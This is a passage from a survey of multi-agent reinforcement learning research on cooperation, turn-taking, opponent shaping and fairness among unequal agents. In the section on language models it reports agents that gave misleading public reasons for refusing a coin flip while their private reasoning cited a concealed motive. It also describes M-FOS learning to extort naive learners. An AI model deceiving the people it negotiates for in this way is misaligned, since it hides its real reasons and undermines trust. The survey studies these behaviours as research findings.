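Plain learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, which works out at 0.3 points per coin for each agent. When the agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour, the figure was about 60%, or 0.1 points per coin.

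### When both agents try to teach the other to yield

Forecasting the other's learning can make a contest over one prize worse. Take a single round of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier (3 for taking alone, 2 if both yield, 1 for yielding alone and 0 for a crash). Let x and y be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 take, and suppose that each agent adjusts its own probability directly. Agent 1's expected payoff is 2 + x − y − 2xy. A plain learner therefore raises x in proportion to 1 − 2y, while a LOLA agent raises it in proportion to

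1 − 2y + η(2 + 4x)

The added term is always positive because agent 1 makes yielding more attractive to agent 2 by taking more often, and it gains when agent 2 yields. But agent 2 does the same. Two identical plain learners that start with the same probability settle at taking with probability 1/2, where they crash in 25% of rounds and average a payoff of 1.5. With η = 0.1, identical LOLA agents settle at 3/4, crash in 56% of rounds and average 0.875. If the agents start with slightly different probabilities, one comes to dominate under either rule. If η is above 1/2, however, neither LOLA agent learns to yield, and they crash every time.

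*COLA* (2022) describes a similar failure in the Tandem game, where two players choose numbers x and y and try to minimize their respective losses, (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Each player gains from raising its own number, but a large sum raises both losses. Plain learners settle where x + y = 1. LOLA agents settle on outcomes that are worse for both, because each raises its number to make the other lower its own. With η = 0.1, the formula gives a sum of 1.25. If the players choose equal numbers, each loss rises from 0 to about 0.31.

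Experiments with newer methods support the same conclusion. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for influencing a co-learner. M-FOS trains a higher-level policy whose action is the agent's policy for the next match. SHAPER uses a network whose memory carries over between matches. The paper's own method, DUOS, learns the update rule itself. After each match of 20 rounds, a network takes what the agent saw, did and earned, and outputs a change to the agent's probability of acting in each situation. Once trained, the network needs no access to the other agent's policy or rewards.

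Each method played 50 matches against copies of itself. The scores below are average rewards, rescaled in each game so that the best method in the tournament gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| LOLA, inferring the other's policy | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| SHAPER | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 |

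LOLA did better than plain learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in Chicken, as the single-round calculation would suggest. In this tournament's version of Chicken, players get 3 each if both yield and 4 for taking alone, and would average 2 by choosing at random. When M-FOS met SHAPER, they earned 0.06 and 0.26 per round, so they must have crashed almost every time. Lee and colleagues suggest that both methods had trained only against plain learners and so learned mainly to exploit them.

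DUOS copies averaged 2.92 in Chicken. Alternation would have given them 2.5, so both must have yielded in nearly every round. This cooperation is only partly emergent, because the designers credited each copy with the average return of the two when DUOS trained against its own copies. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues used a simpler form of the DUOS rule, which became an ordinary learner's update and did not influence the other agent.

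LOLA's successors are also hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues left out two recent methods because they could reproduce the published results in only one of three runs for one and none of six for the other.

### Varied partners and a memory of the game

Agents may not need an explicit model of how their partner learns if they have to work out what kind of partner they are facing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents remembered the whole game so far but were not told who their partner was.

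Agents that trained this way came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues explain the process in stages, and tested each stage separately:

1. An agent that trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. Its network weights stayed the same throughout the game, so it was adapting through its memory alone.
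2. An adaptable agent can be exploited. Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, drawing its partner into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward for itself.
3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more, at first within a game and then, as training changed their weights, from one game to the next.

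Mixed training combines these stages. Games against fixed strategies keep an agent adaptable, and this lets another learner push it towards cooperation.

Two further experiments removed parts of the setup, and in both the agents ended up defecting. In one, the agents trained only against another learner, so they never faced unfamiliar strategies. In the other, they met the same mixture of partners but knew from the start which one they were facing. Varied partners were therefore not enough unless the agents also had to infer each partner's strategy from its behaviour.

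This cooperation fits the definition of emergence better than the cooperation in LOLA or DUOS does. Each agent learned from its own reward and had no access to the other's parameters, and the fixed partners were random, not chosen for willingness to reciprocate. Weis and colleagues also got cooperation from a standard learning algorithm. The designers supplied the mixture of partners and a network that can use a long history.

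Perfectly rational players who know which round is the last would defect in every round, by the same reasoning that rules out alternation in the costly contest. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to act as if the game had no end. Larger networks might learn to defect near the end.

Training with varied partners might also help agents find a coin-flip convention, which neither of two ordinary learners has a reason to start. If some partners already followed a lamp, an agent would have a reason to respond to it from the beginning. Including partners that alternate might similarly help agents learn to take turns. Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so both ideas are untried in their setup.

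### A trust variable inside the agent

*In Trust We Survive* adds a number to each agent that represents its trust in others. Trust lies between −1 and 1, and after each step it changes by

αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

where T is the current trust and T̄ its long-run average. The support signal s is high when things go well for the agent, for example when plenty of the resource remains nearby. The signal d measures dissatisfaction, such as damage or a local shortage. The weights α, β and γ control how strongly each part counts. An agent needs no messages from others and does not have to know who they are.

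Trust also affects how much the agent explores. At each step, the exploration rate rises by 10%, up to 0.9, if trust fluctuates a lot, and falls by 0.5% otherwise. An agent that trusts others and finds its situation stable mostly follows what it has learned.

In the grid harvesting game, a tile yields little or nothing for a while after it is harvested. Over 30 runs, agents with trust clashed less often over resources than the same learners without it. They also had fewer tiles out of use at a time and left more of the resource at the end of each episode. The agents with trust showed more restraint, but we can't tell from these measures whether they took turns at a tile, avoided each other or just harvested less.

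The second game is set in a tower with one agent on each of four floors. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent may eat 0, 1 or 2 units. If the top two eat 2 units each, the bottom two get nothing. An agent's reward is the amount it eats, or −1 if it has starved. After every round, the agents move to randomly chosen floors.

Even if everyone ate greedily, the random floors would give each agent an average of one unit per round, as a fair coin would. But hunger builds up, and an agent would have a 1 in 8 chance of being on one of the bottom two floors three times in a row. Equal average shares are therefore not enough to keep everyone alive. The agents do better if each eats one unit, which is possible only because the food is divisible. With a single indivisible meal, they would have to take turns.

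Agents with trust succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, while two standard table-based learners never reached stable cooperation. When all the agents had to eat 2 units for the first 200 episodes, success started near zero but still passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

The designers built part of this outcome into the agents, because they chose the signals that raise or lower trust and intended high trust to encourage moderation. The exploration rule may also explain much of the outcome. Read literally, the formula for choosing actions makes a distrustful agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 follow what it has learned only 10% of the time. Such an agent would act mostly at random, and in the Honey-Jar Game random agents took turns better than learners. Agents that explored just as much but had no trust variable would make a better comparison.

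The researchers also entered the trust-based agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, where it had the highest success rate. A game counted as a success if the agent averaged more than 2.5 points per round. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average exactly 2.5, so perfect alternation would have counted as a failure.

### Concern for others that varies during training

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla kept their loss-aversion penalty in place throughout training. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead changed how much agents cared about each other from episode to episode, then tested them with selfish rewards. During training, agent i's reward was

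rᵢ′ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is what agent j earned in the game and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on it. The weights for each agent add up to 1, and Baker drew new ones at random for every episode. Each agent saw only a noisy version of the weights, with a different amount of noise for each agent.

In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 4. In a single round, an agent does better to cooperate if the weight on its own reward is below 2/3, and to defect if it is above. Random weights therefore produce both kinds of partner. An agent that can't see the weights clearly has to judge its partner by the partner's behavior, so it has a reason to learn to reciprocate.

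At test, each agent cared only about its own reward and knew that the others did too. The trained agents still cooperated with each other, and defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained only on their own reward always defected. Reciprocity never appeared when agents trained with equally shared rewards and no noise. In a three-player version, agents also learned to judge a player by watching how it treated someone else, provided training included noise.

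These results are partly emergent, because the designers rewarded agents for helping others during training but did not reward reciprocity. The tests show how the trained policies behave when rewards are selfish. They do not show whether cooperation would last if the agents kept learning from selfish rewards alone.

Two of Baker's other games are closer to a contest over limited places, and in both the agents left at least one agent out. In Prisoner's Buddy, each agent chooses a partner or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. With five players, at least one always lacks a partner. The selfish learners formed no pairs. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode, which left the same agent out. If the agents had taken turns being left out, the total would have been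 the same and each agent would have had an equal share.

Oasis is a simulated physical world in which three agents must eat to survive and can attack each other, but there is only enough food for two. Among selfish learners, deaths were spread fairly evenly, but the agents were fighting rather than sharing, and they died more often than Baker's agents. With the highest level of noise in training, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food. Concern for others during training therefore reduced the fighting but produced something close to a dominance convention, in which two agents dominated the third.

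### Contracts

Agents could avoid much of this learning problem if they could make binding agreements. Baker cites *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) as evidence that agents can learn to cooperate when given an explicit mechanism for contracts over future actions, but he points out that such contracts are hard to define when cooperation takes a long sequence of moves. "I yield now and you yield next time" is easy to write down in the Battle of the Exes, but in Gathering the designer would first have to decide which movements count as yielding.

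A contract can instead transfer rewards. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a third learner, called a principal, to the Coin Game. The principal offers payments to the two players and learns to maximise their combined reward. One comparison method gives each player a constant share of the total, an idea the researchers trace to work on contracts by Christoffersen and colleagues.

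When players share all rewards equally, neither has a reason to take a coin of the other's colour. The taker gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the total falls by 1 and each player's share falls by half a point. In the costly contest, a lone taker gets 4 and two fighters get 1 each. With equal shares, each player gets 2 if one yields and 1 if both fight, so a player whose rival takes the prize does better to yield. This is true even in a single round, so yielding doesn't depend on patience or the threat of future fighting.

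But the contract also removes the reason to take turns. If the same agent takes the prize every time and hands over half its value, both earn as much as they would by alternating. A record of winners would then look like dominance, as it did for the pursuers with a shared reward. The designer wrote this sharing into the rewards, so it is not emergent. If a principal learns the payments, the agents may still learn who takes and who yields, but the designer sets the principal's goal of a high combined reward.

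### Language models that already know about coin flips

A language model doesn't have to discover turn-taking or coin flips by trial and error, because its training data describes both. So if two models agree to flip a coin, the convention is not emergent. Experiments can still show whether models will accept a rule that was in their training data.

In *Trilemma* (2026), language-model agents negotiate on behalf of colleagues who are dividing up work. Some agents want to avoid a particular pairing and have reasons to keep quiet about it. A random draw would settle a deadlock, but the agents mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots in only 11 of 80 runs, and carried one out in two. The same agent made most of the proposals. The agents with a pairing to avoid often refused, because the draw gave them a 50% chance of getting it.

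The refusals make sense because, unlike in Chicken, refusing did not lead to a crash. An agent that refused could keep arguing, and winning a later toss would not make up for a forbidden pairing. Some agents also gave misleading reasons for refusing. One told the others that a draw would reopen a settled decision, but in its private reasoning it referred to the risk of the forbidden pairing. In a run from another condition, an agent revealed the obstacle it had decided not to mention, because it judged disclosure less harmful than the coin flip.

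The models proposed these coin flips, a familiar human institution, and mostly rejected them. That describes the coin flips better than calling them an example of emergent institutions, as *Trilemma* does.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) uses a different test, in which a model chooses a package of work assignments for itself and another model. Each model has a credit balance and pays 10 credits in upkeep every round. In the basic setting, the other model never learns of the choice, so it can't refuse or return a favour. A generous choice there would show that a model is willing to share, but not that two models can settle on a convention. In another setting, future partners can see earlier choices, which gives the model a reason to protect its reputation.

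Researchers could test whether language models take turns by having them play the Battle of the Exes for a hundred rounds, with an unfamiliar description of the game and neutral names for the two shops. The order of wins would show whether the models alternate. Researchers could then change the payoffs so that alternating no longer earns the models more, to see whether they take turns because of the higher payoff or because their training text describes turn-taking as fair.

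## Experiments with unequal agents

Theory predicts that two agents will stop taking turns once the stronger one would gain more by fighting than by waiting for its turn. A direct test would give one agent an advantage in a contest over a single prize and record who wins each round. Most experiments with unequal agents have other purposes and vary what the agents earn, what they can do, how they learn or what they count as a fair split, usually in games with many prizes.

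### Unequal rewards

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) made the agents unequal in two existing games. Coins is a version of the Coin Game with the usual scoring, in which an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other agent takes one of its coins. In Harvest, ten agents share a pool of apples much like that of Perolat and colleagues, with the same kind of tagging beam. All the agents learn independently with deep Q-networks, and Demir and colleagues repeated each setting ten times.

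In one version of each game, half the agents earn 0.5 points per coin or apple and the other half earn 1.5. In Coins, the losses also change, so that the high-reward agent loses 3 points when the other takes its coin and the low-reward agent loses 1. If the two colours are equally common and both agents cooperate fully by taking only their own, the high-reward agent averages 0.75 points per coin collected, three times the low-reward agent's 0.25.

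This inequality multiplies a selfish agent's gains and losses by 1.5 or 0.5, which does not change its best policy. Even so, plain low-reward learners in Harvest fired more than high-reward ones, perhaps because a network learns differently from smaller rewards.

The inequality does matter to agents that compare their earnings. Demir and colleagues tested two methods that penalise unequal totals. Inequity aversion works like the loss-aversion penalty of Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, with a running total in which older rewards count for less. Social value orientation, which they take from McKee and colleagues, penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' earnings and its own departs from a target, in this case equality.

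Both methods can make defection more attractive. When the low-reward agent in Coins takes a coin of the other colour, it gains 0.5 and the other agent loses 3, so the gap shrinks by 3.5 points. The high-reward agent incurs a penalty for being ahead even if it takes only its own coins.

In Harvest, inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for earning less that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the apples. With social value orientation, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap in rewards.

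Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, also found inequity aversion hard to tune. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, it failed to produce cooperation with either the original or rescaled payoffs. They changed all agents' rewards in the same way, so they did not test unequal agents. Their own method, DRIVE, has neighbours exchange reward differences, which makes it insensitive to a change of scale that affects everyone. When two neighbours both take part in the exchange, an agent's new reward equals its partner's latest reward, plus its partner's average, minus its own average. Two agents with steady rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 would then receive −0.5 and 2.5. DRIVE therefore reverses a difference that neither agent caused, and it would need to be tested separately with unequal agents.

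### Comparing each agent with its own best and worst

Demir and colleagues give an example of how raw totals mislead. Two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three, so the defector looks like the victim. But on a scale from 0 for each prisoner's own worst outcome to 1 for their own best, the defector is at 1 and the cooperator at 0.

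Their correction to the two penalties has three parts:

1. It replaces an agent's running total e with (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min), where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest totals that the agent has had so far.
2. It gives each agent its own weight on the social part of the reward, so that the designer can hold agents with more influence to a stricter standard.
3. It lets agents learn about each other's totals only from agents they can see, which may pass on older estimates of the rest.

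| Game | What differs | Plain learners | With penalties for unequal totals | With corrected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | points per coin | take coins of both colours and average about 0 | some cooperation | each takes mostly or only its own colour |
| Coins | effect of taking the other's coin | both act selfishly | more cooperation | more cooperation, and sooner |
| Harvest | points per apple | fight and overharvest | low-reward agents stop moving or target the others | both types harvest, with less fighting |
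| Harvest | reach of the beam | fight, with wider beams more effective | less fighting, but a large gap between the types | less fighting and little or no gap |

The versions with unequal rewards are favourable tests of the correction because the designers created the inequality with a constant multiplier, and rescaling each agent's total to its own range cancels such a multiplier. Demir and colleagues tested the three parts only together, so the results do not show how much each one contributed.

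The correction may fail to detect a dominance convention. In the Battle of the Exes with payoffs of 3 and 2, an agent that always goes to the worse shop earns 2 every round, and its running total climbs towards a limit. If the agent has never had a better run, this total is always the highest it has reached, so its rescaled total is 1. The winner's rescaled total is also 1, so the method finds no inequality to correct.

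These games cannot easily show turn-taking either, because Demir and colleagues, like Leibo and colleagues, define social dilemmas in a way that excludes contests in which the agents would do best by taking turns.

Experiments with people also find that inequality reduces cooperation, but the results differ on which players cooperate less. Demir and colleagues' review describes several studies of unequal Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the disadvantaged players defected more often, and another in which players with high rewards were particularly unlikely to cooperate.

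### A wider beam and a biased supply of coins

In another version of Harvest, five of the ten agents have a beam with a wider reach. This comes closest to unequal strength, because these agents can remove their rivals more easily. Plain learners ended up fighting, and those with the wider beam fought more effectively. But equal agents in a similar game by Perolat and colleagues also learned to tag each other. The agents in the unequal version had no sharing convention that the wider beam could break, so the result does not test the predicted limit.

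The corrected methods reduced the fighting and largely removed the gap between the two types of agent. Demir and colleagues achieved this by giving agents with the wider beam 1.5 times as much weight on the social part of their reward. The result was only partly emergent, because the designers had to know which agents were stronger and build extra restraint into their rewards.

An extra power can also harm the agent that has it. In the second version of Coins, one agent can bias the supply. After it takes a coin of the other colour, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. Among selfish learners, this agent earned less than its partner. The partner took many of the new coins, each of which cost the agent 2 points. A power that helps in a single move can do harm once the other agent has had time to respond, so a designer can't identify the stronger agent from its abilities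 alone.

### Skill as a multiplier on reward

Tłuczek and colleagues gave each agent a hidden skill that multiplies its reward. In their Coin Game, a coin of the agent's own colour is worth 1 and any other coin 0.2, before multiplication. Taking a coin of the other colour doesn't directly reduce the other agent's reward. As in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a principal offers the agents contracts. Here the principal gives both agents the same share of what they produce and keeps the rest. The agents lose a small fixed amount of reward for each step they play, and either can reject the contract.

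Tłuczek and colleagues rewarded the principal for its own profit and penalised it when wealth was unequal among the agents and itself. They compared this principal with several others, averaging each result over five training runs. Equality is again one minus the Gini coefficient.

| Contract | Total wealth | Equality | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 |
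| Principal that maximises its own profit | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share of two-thirds for the agents | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Principal also rewarded for the agents' output | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 |
| Principal penalised for unequal wealth | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The figures without a principal cover only the two agents, while the others also count the principal. When the principal was penalised for inequality, the three parties ended with nearly equal shares and the total did not fall. However, the poorest party had 14.7, compared with 18.0 without a principal. The contract equalises the agents partly by giving about a third of the wealth to a principal that collects no coins.

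A contract that gives both agents the same share can equalise their pay if that share changes with the situation. Suppose each agent collects one coin of its own colour. The skilled agent's coin is worth 2 and the other agent's is worth 1. If the principal pays out half the coin's value when the skilled agent is about to collect and the full value when the other agent is, both agents and the principal end up with 1. Tłuczek and colleagues do not establish whether their principal learned such a rule.

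Tłuczek and colleagues state that less skilled agents have less incentive to move and that they stagnate, but they do not measure this. Without a principal, the poorer agent still earned 40% of the total. In principle, multiplying an agent's rewards by a constant changes its best policy only when the smaller rewards no longer cover its costs. They do not report the skill values, so it isn't clear how close the weaker agent was to that point.

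Skill in this game also differs from strength. Both agents move equally fast, and chance decides ties. The skilled agent gains more from a coin but is no better at getting it. The worked example for a contest over one prize suggests that this kind of inequality is easier for turn-taking to survive. Suppose two players are equally likely to win a fight, a fight costs each of them 0.1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the prize is worth v to one player, that player keeps alternating as long as

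0.5 ≤ 0.1/v + 0.474

which allows v to be as high as 3.8. By contrast, if the prize is worth 1 to both, alternation fails when one player wins more than 57.4% of the fights. That player would win only about 1.35 fights for each one it lost.

### Extortion of a naive learner

One agent may also be better at learning than the other. M-FOS, one of the methods in Lee and colleagues' tournament, learns to influence how its partner learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues tested it in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) on the same Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used for LOLA. Each agent scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect.

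After each match, a naive learner adjusts its policy slightly to increase its return against the policy it just faced. M-FOS takes both policies from the last match as input and chooses its own policy for the next. It is trained to maximize its total return over 100 matches, so it may choose a policy that does worse now if this makes the learner easier to exploit later. It does not need the learner's update rule, because it learns in training how the learner responds. M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the naive learner −2.14.

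Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS rediscovered extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation profitable for its partner but keeps most of the gain. For example, it can choose its next move according to the previous round as follows:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
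| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The partner's long-run payoff then depends on how often it cooperates:

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average payoff | Extortioner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| At random, half the time | −1.79 | −1.36 |
| Always | −1.57 | −0.71 |

In every row, the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner relative to the −2 that both get by always defecting. A learner that adjusts only to its own return still does best by always cooperating. It gets more than it would under mutual defection, but less than the −1 it would get if both cooperated. Lu and colleagues point out that if an agent understood that the extortioner can change its policy, it could refuse to cooperate until it received better terms.

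The learner averages −2.14, although it would get at least −2 by always defecting, so extortion alone does not explain its losses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how M-FOS changes its behaviour as the learner adapts. M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat, which teaches the learner to cooperate, and then switches between extortion and outright defection, so the learner's payoff keeps rising and falling. The learner loses most when M-FOS defects while the learner is still cooperating.

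M-FOS learned to extort without being programmed to, and Dharna and colleagues report that this surprised the researchers. Its advantage came from what it could observe and how far ahead it could plan, not from a difference in payoffs. When two M-FOS agents trained together, they learned to cooperate. Lu and colleagues started that training with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The copies of M-FOS that did badly against each other in Lee and colleagues' tournament apparently lacked this training.

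A better learner could also use extortion in a contest over one prize, but the weaker learner could limit its losses by fighting. If the players are equally strong and a fight takes 0.1 from each, each can average 0.4 per round by fighting. A patient extortioner could therefore take almost 60% of the prizes in the long run, but no more, because a partner offered less than 40% would do better to fight. Greater strength raises this limit by reducing what the weaker player can get by fighting. Greater learning ability only lets an agent get closer to the limit, or exceed it for a while, as M-FOS did, until its partner learns to resist.

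### Who moves first

Agents of equal ability can still end up unequal if one commits to a choice before the other. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) studies games in which a leader acts first and the others respond. Suppose two people want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. If they go together, the one who gets their favourite receives 2 and the other receives 1. If they go separately, both receive nothing. Whoever commits first to their favourite gets 2, because the other does better to follow than to go alone. An agent that always commits first would therefore get the larger payoff every time without having to fight for it.

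If the two alternate as leaders, each averages 1.5. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi argue that strict alternation can be unfair when the situation changes from round to round. For example, if the leader's prize is worth 4 in odd rounds and 2 in even ones, the agent that leads first always gets the larger prize. It earns 8 over four rounds, while the other earns 4. If they lead in the order A, B, B, A, both earn 6.

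Their solution adds a mediator, a separate learner that chooses the leader in each state. It tracks the rewards each agent has received and aims to maximise a measure of fairness, which in their experiments was the return of the worst-off agent. The agents still choose their own actions and try to maximise only their own rewards. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi report that the agents acted more fairly with the mediator, because an agent that behaves fairly as leader can get the role again. The designers set the mediator's goal and gave it the power to choose the leader, so the agents did not develop the rule for sharing the role themselves.

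### Different ideas of a fair split

Unequal agents may lack the obvious fair division that two equal agents have. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two players who want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

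| Rule | Payoffs | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | the total |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | the payoff of the worse-off player |
| A fair coin that both see | 3, 1.5 on average | the product of the two payoffs |

Alternating between the concerts gives the same averages as the coin. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, the fair coin would be best by all three measures. With unequal payoffs, a different rule is best by each measure, and none of the measures depends on which player is which.

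Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with LOLA and with a form of tit-for-tat that aims for a chosen measure of fairness and punishes departures from it. They then compared agents that had trained together with agents from different pairs. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and Coin Game, agents from different pairs typically cooperated. In the unequal games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if both had trained for the same measure of fairness, and much worse if they had trained for different ones.

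The LOLA agents had no explicit concept of fairness, but separate training runs settled on different concerts. Agents trained together did well, but when one that had learned to choose Bach was paired with one that had learned to choose Stravinsky, both got nothing.

In a second game, two agents earn the highest combined reward by always collecting a coin that they can only take together, but one benefits from it more than the other. A fairer rule lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes collect a coin of its own instead. Agents that aimed for the highest combined reward sometimes mistook this for defection and punished it.

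The same failure could affect agents that take turns. Suppose a stronger agent has learned to win two rounds and yield the third, while a weaker agent from another pair has learned strict alternation. If both keep to their own timetable, and both expect the stronger agent to win first, six rounds go as follows:

| Round | Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes | yields | stronger agent wins |
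| 2 | takes | takes | fight |
| 3 | yields | yields | nobody takes the prize |
| 4 | takes | takes | fight |
| 5 | takes | yields | stronger agent wins |
| 6 | yields | takes | weaker agent wins |

Half the rounds go wrong, although each agent is following a rule that would work with a partner from its own pair.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that each have a list of acceptable fairness measures. When an agent detects that its partner is following a different measure, it picks again from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures on that list. In the concert game, this prevented failure whenever the two agents' lists had a measure in common.

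However, an agent that accepts more than one measure can lose out to an agent that doesn't. Suppose a player either insists on its preferred concert or accepts both, and two players who accept both end up at each concert half the time. Ignoring the rounds they lose before agreeing, the payoffs are:

| | Second player accepts both | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
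| **First player insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

For both players, these payoffs are ranked as in Chicken. Flexible agents can settle a disagreement about fairness, but their designers then face a new contest over which agent should be flexible. The method also requires each agent to know the other's rewards, which independent learners don't know.

### Mixed preferences

Agents may also have different targets for inequality. With social value orientation, each agent can have its own target for the ratio of the others' earnings to its own. The ratio is expressed as an angle, which is 45° when earnings are equal and smaller when the agent is ahead.

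In the Battle of the Exes with payoffs of 3 and 2, a dominance convention puts the winner at about 34° and the loser at about 56°. If those are their targets, neither incurs a penalty, and the penalty would discourage them from taking turns. If both have a target of 45°, the penalty discourages dominance. If both have a target of 34°, each prefers to be the winner. Mixed preferences could therefore settle who dominates without any difference in strength, while two agents that both prefer to win would have more reason to compete. Demir and colleagues gave all their agents a target of 45°, so their experiments do not test this.

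### A direct test of strength and turn-taking

None of these experiments makes one agent faster or stronger in a contest over a single prize and then measures alternation. The nearest evidence comes from Foley and colleagues' simulated groups, where the top-ranked learner abandoned a convention based on who was host once fighting brought it as much reward as yielding. This fits the prediction, but those learners met many different partners, and the convention did not require them to take turns.

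A direct test could use the worked example as its game:

1. Two independent learners play a continuous series of one-step rounds for a prize worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. If both take, the stronger wins with probability q and each loses 0.1. If both yield, nobody gets the prize.
2. Each agent sees who last took the prize without a fight. This is enough for a rule under which the turn stays with its holder until the other agent yields.
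3. The agents start with policies that alternate in this way at q = 0.5. The researcher then raises q and lets them continue to learn and explore.
4. The researcher switches learning off, records the order of wins, and compares the alternation scores with those of random agents that have the same difference in strength.

Starting with agents that already alternate separates the effect of inequality on alternation from the difficulty of learning it. Even equal agents often fail to learn to take turns, so if untrained, unequal agents failed, inequality might not be the cause. Twenty training runs at each value of q would be a reasonable minimum. If each run had a one-in-four chance of preserving alternation, the chance that all twenty would lose it would be about 0.3%.

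The theory makes a different prediction for each level of strength. S and W mark rounds that the stronger and weaker agents win.

| Stronger agent's chance of winning a fight | Does alternation survive? | Other rules that could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | yes | a fair coin |
| 0.55 | yes | the rota S S W S W |
| 0.59 | no | the rota S S W S W, or a coin weighted three to two |
| 0.65 | no | the rota S S W, or a coin weighted two to one |
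| 0.75 | no | the rota S S S W |
| 0.95 | no | dominance |

The agents would need a longer memory to follow the rotas and a shared signal to use the coins. The researcher could add these in separate versions of the experiment. If agents at q = 0.59 fought without a signal but shared when they could see a coin weighted three to two, this would support the claim that inequality had ruled out equal shares but not all sharing.

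Alternation might fail because the stronger agent receives more rewards and the two agents therefore learn at different rates, rather than because they respond to the gain from fighting. Changing the penalty for a fight would help to rule this out. Raising each agent's penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the limit on q from 0.574 to 0.674, so at q = 0.62 alternation should fail with the lower penalty and survive with the higher one. If alternation failed at the same value of q whatever the penalty, the agents would not be responding to the gain from fighting.

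In the race on nine squares, a faster agent always wins, so a test of speed there would cover only the case where theory predicts dominance. Random delays at the start would let the slower agent arrive first in some rounds, and the researcher could adjust the delays to produce the same values of q. The race would also have to penalize both agents whenever neither yields.
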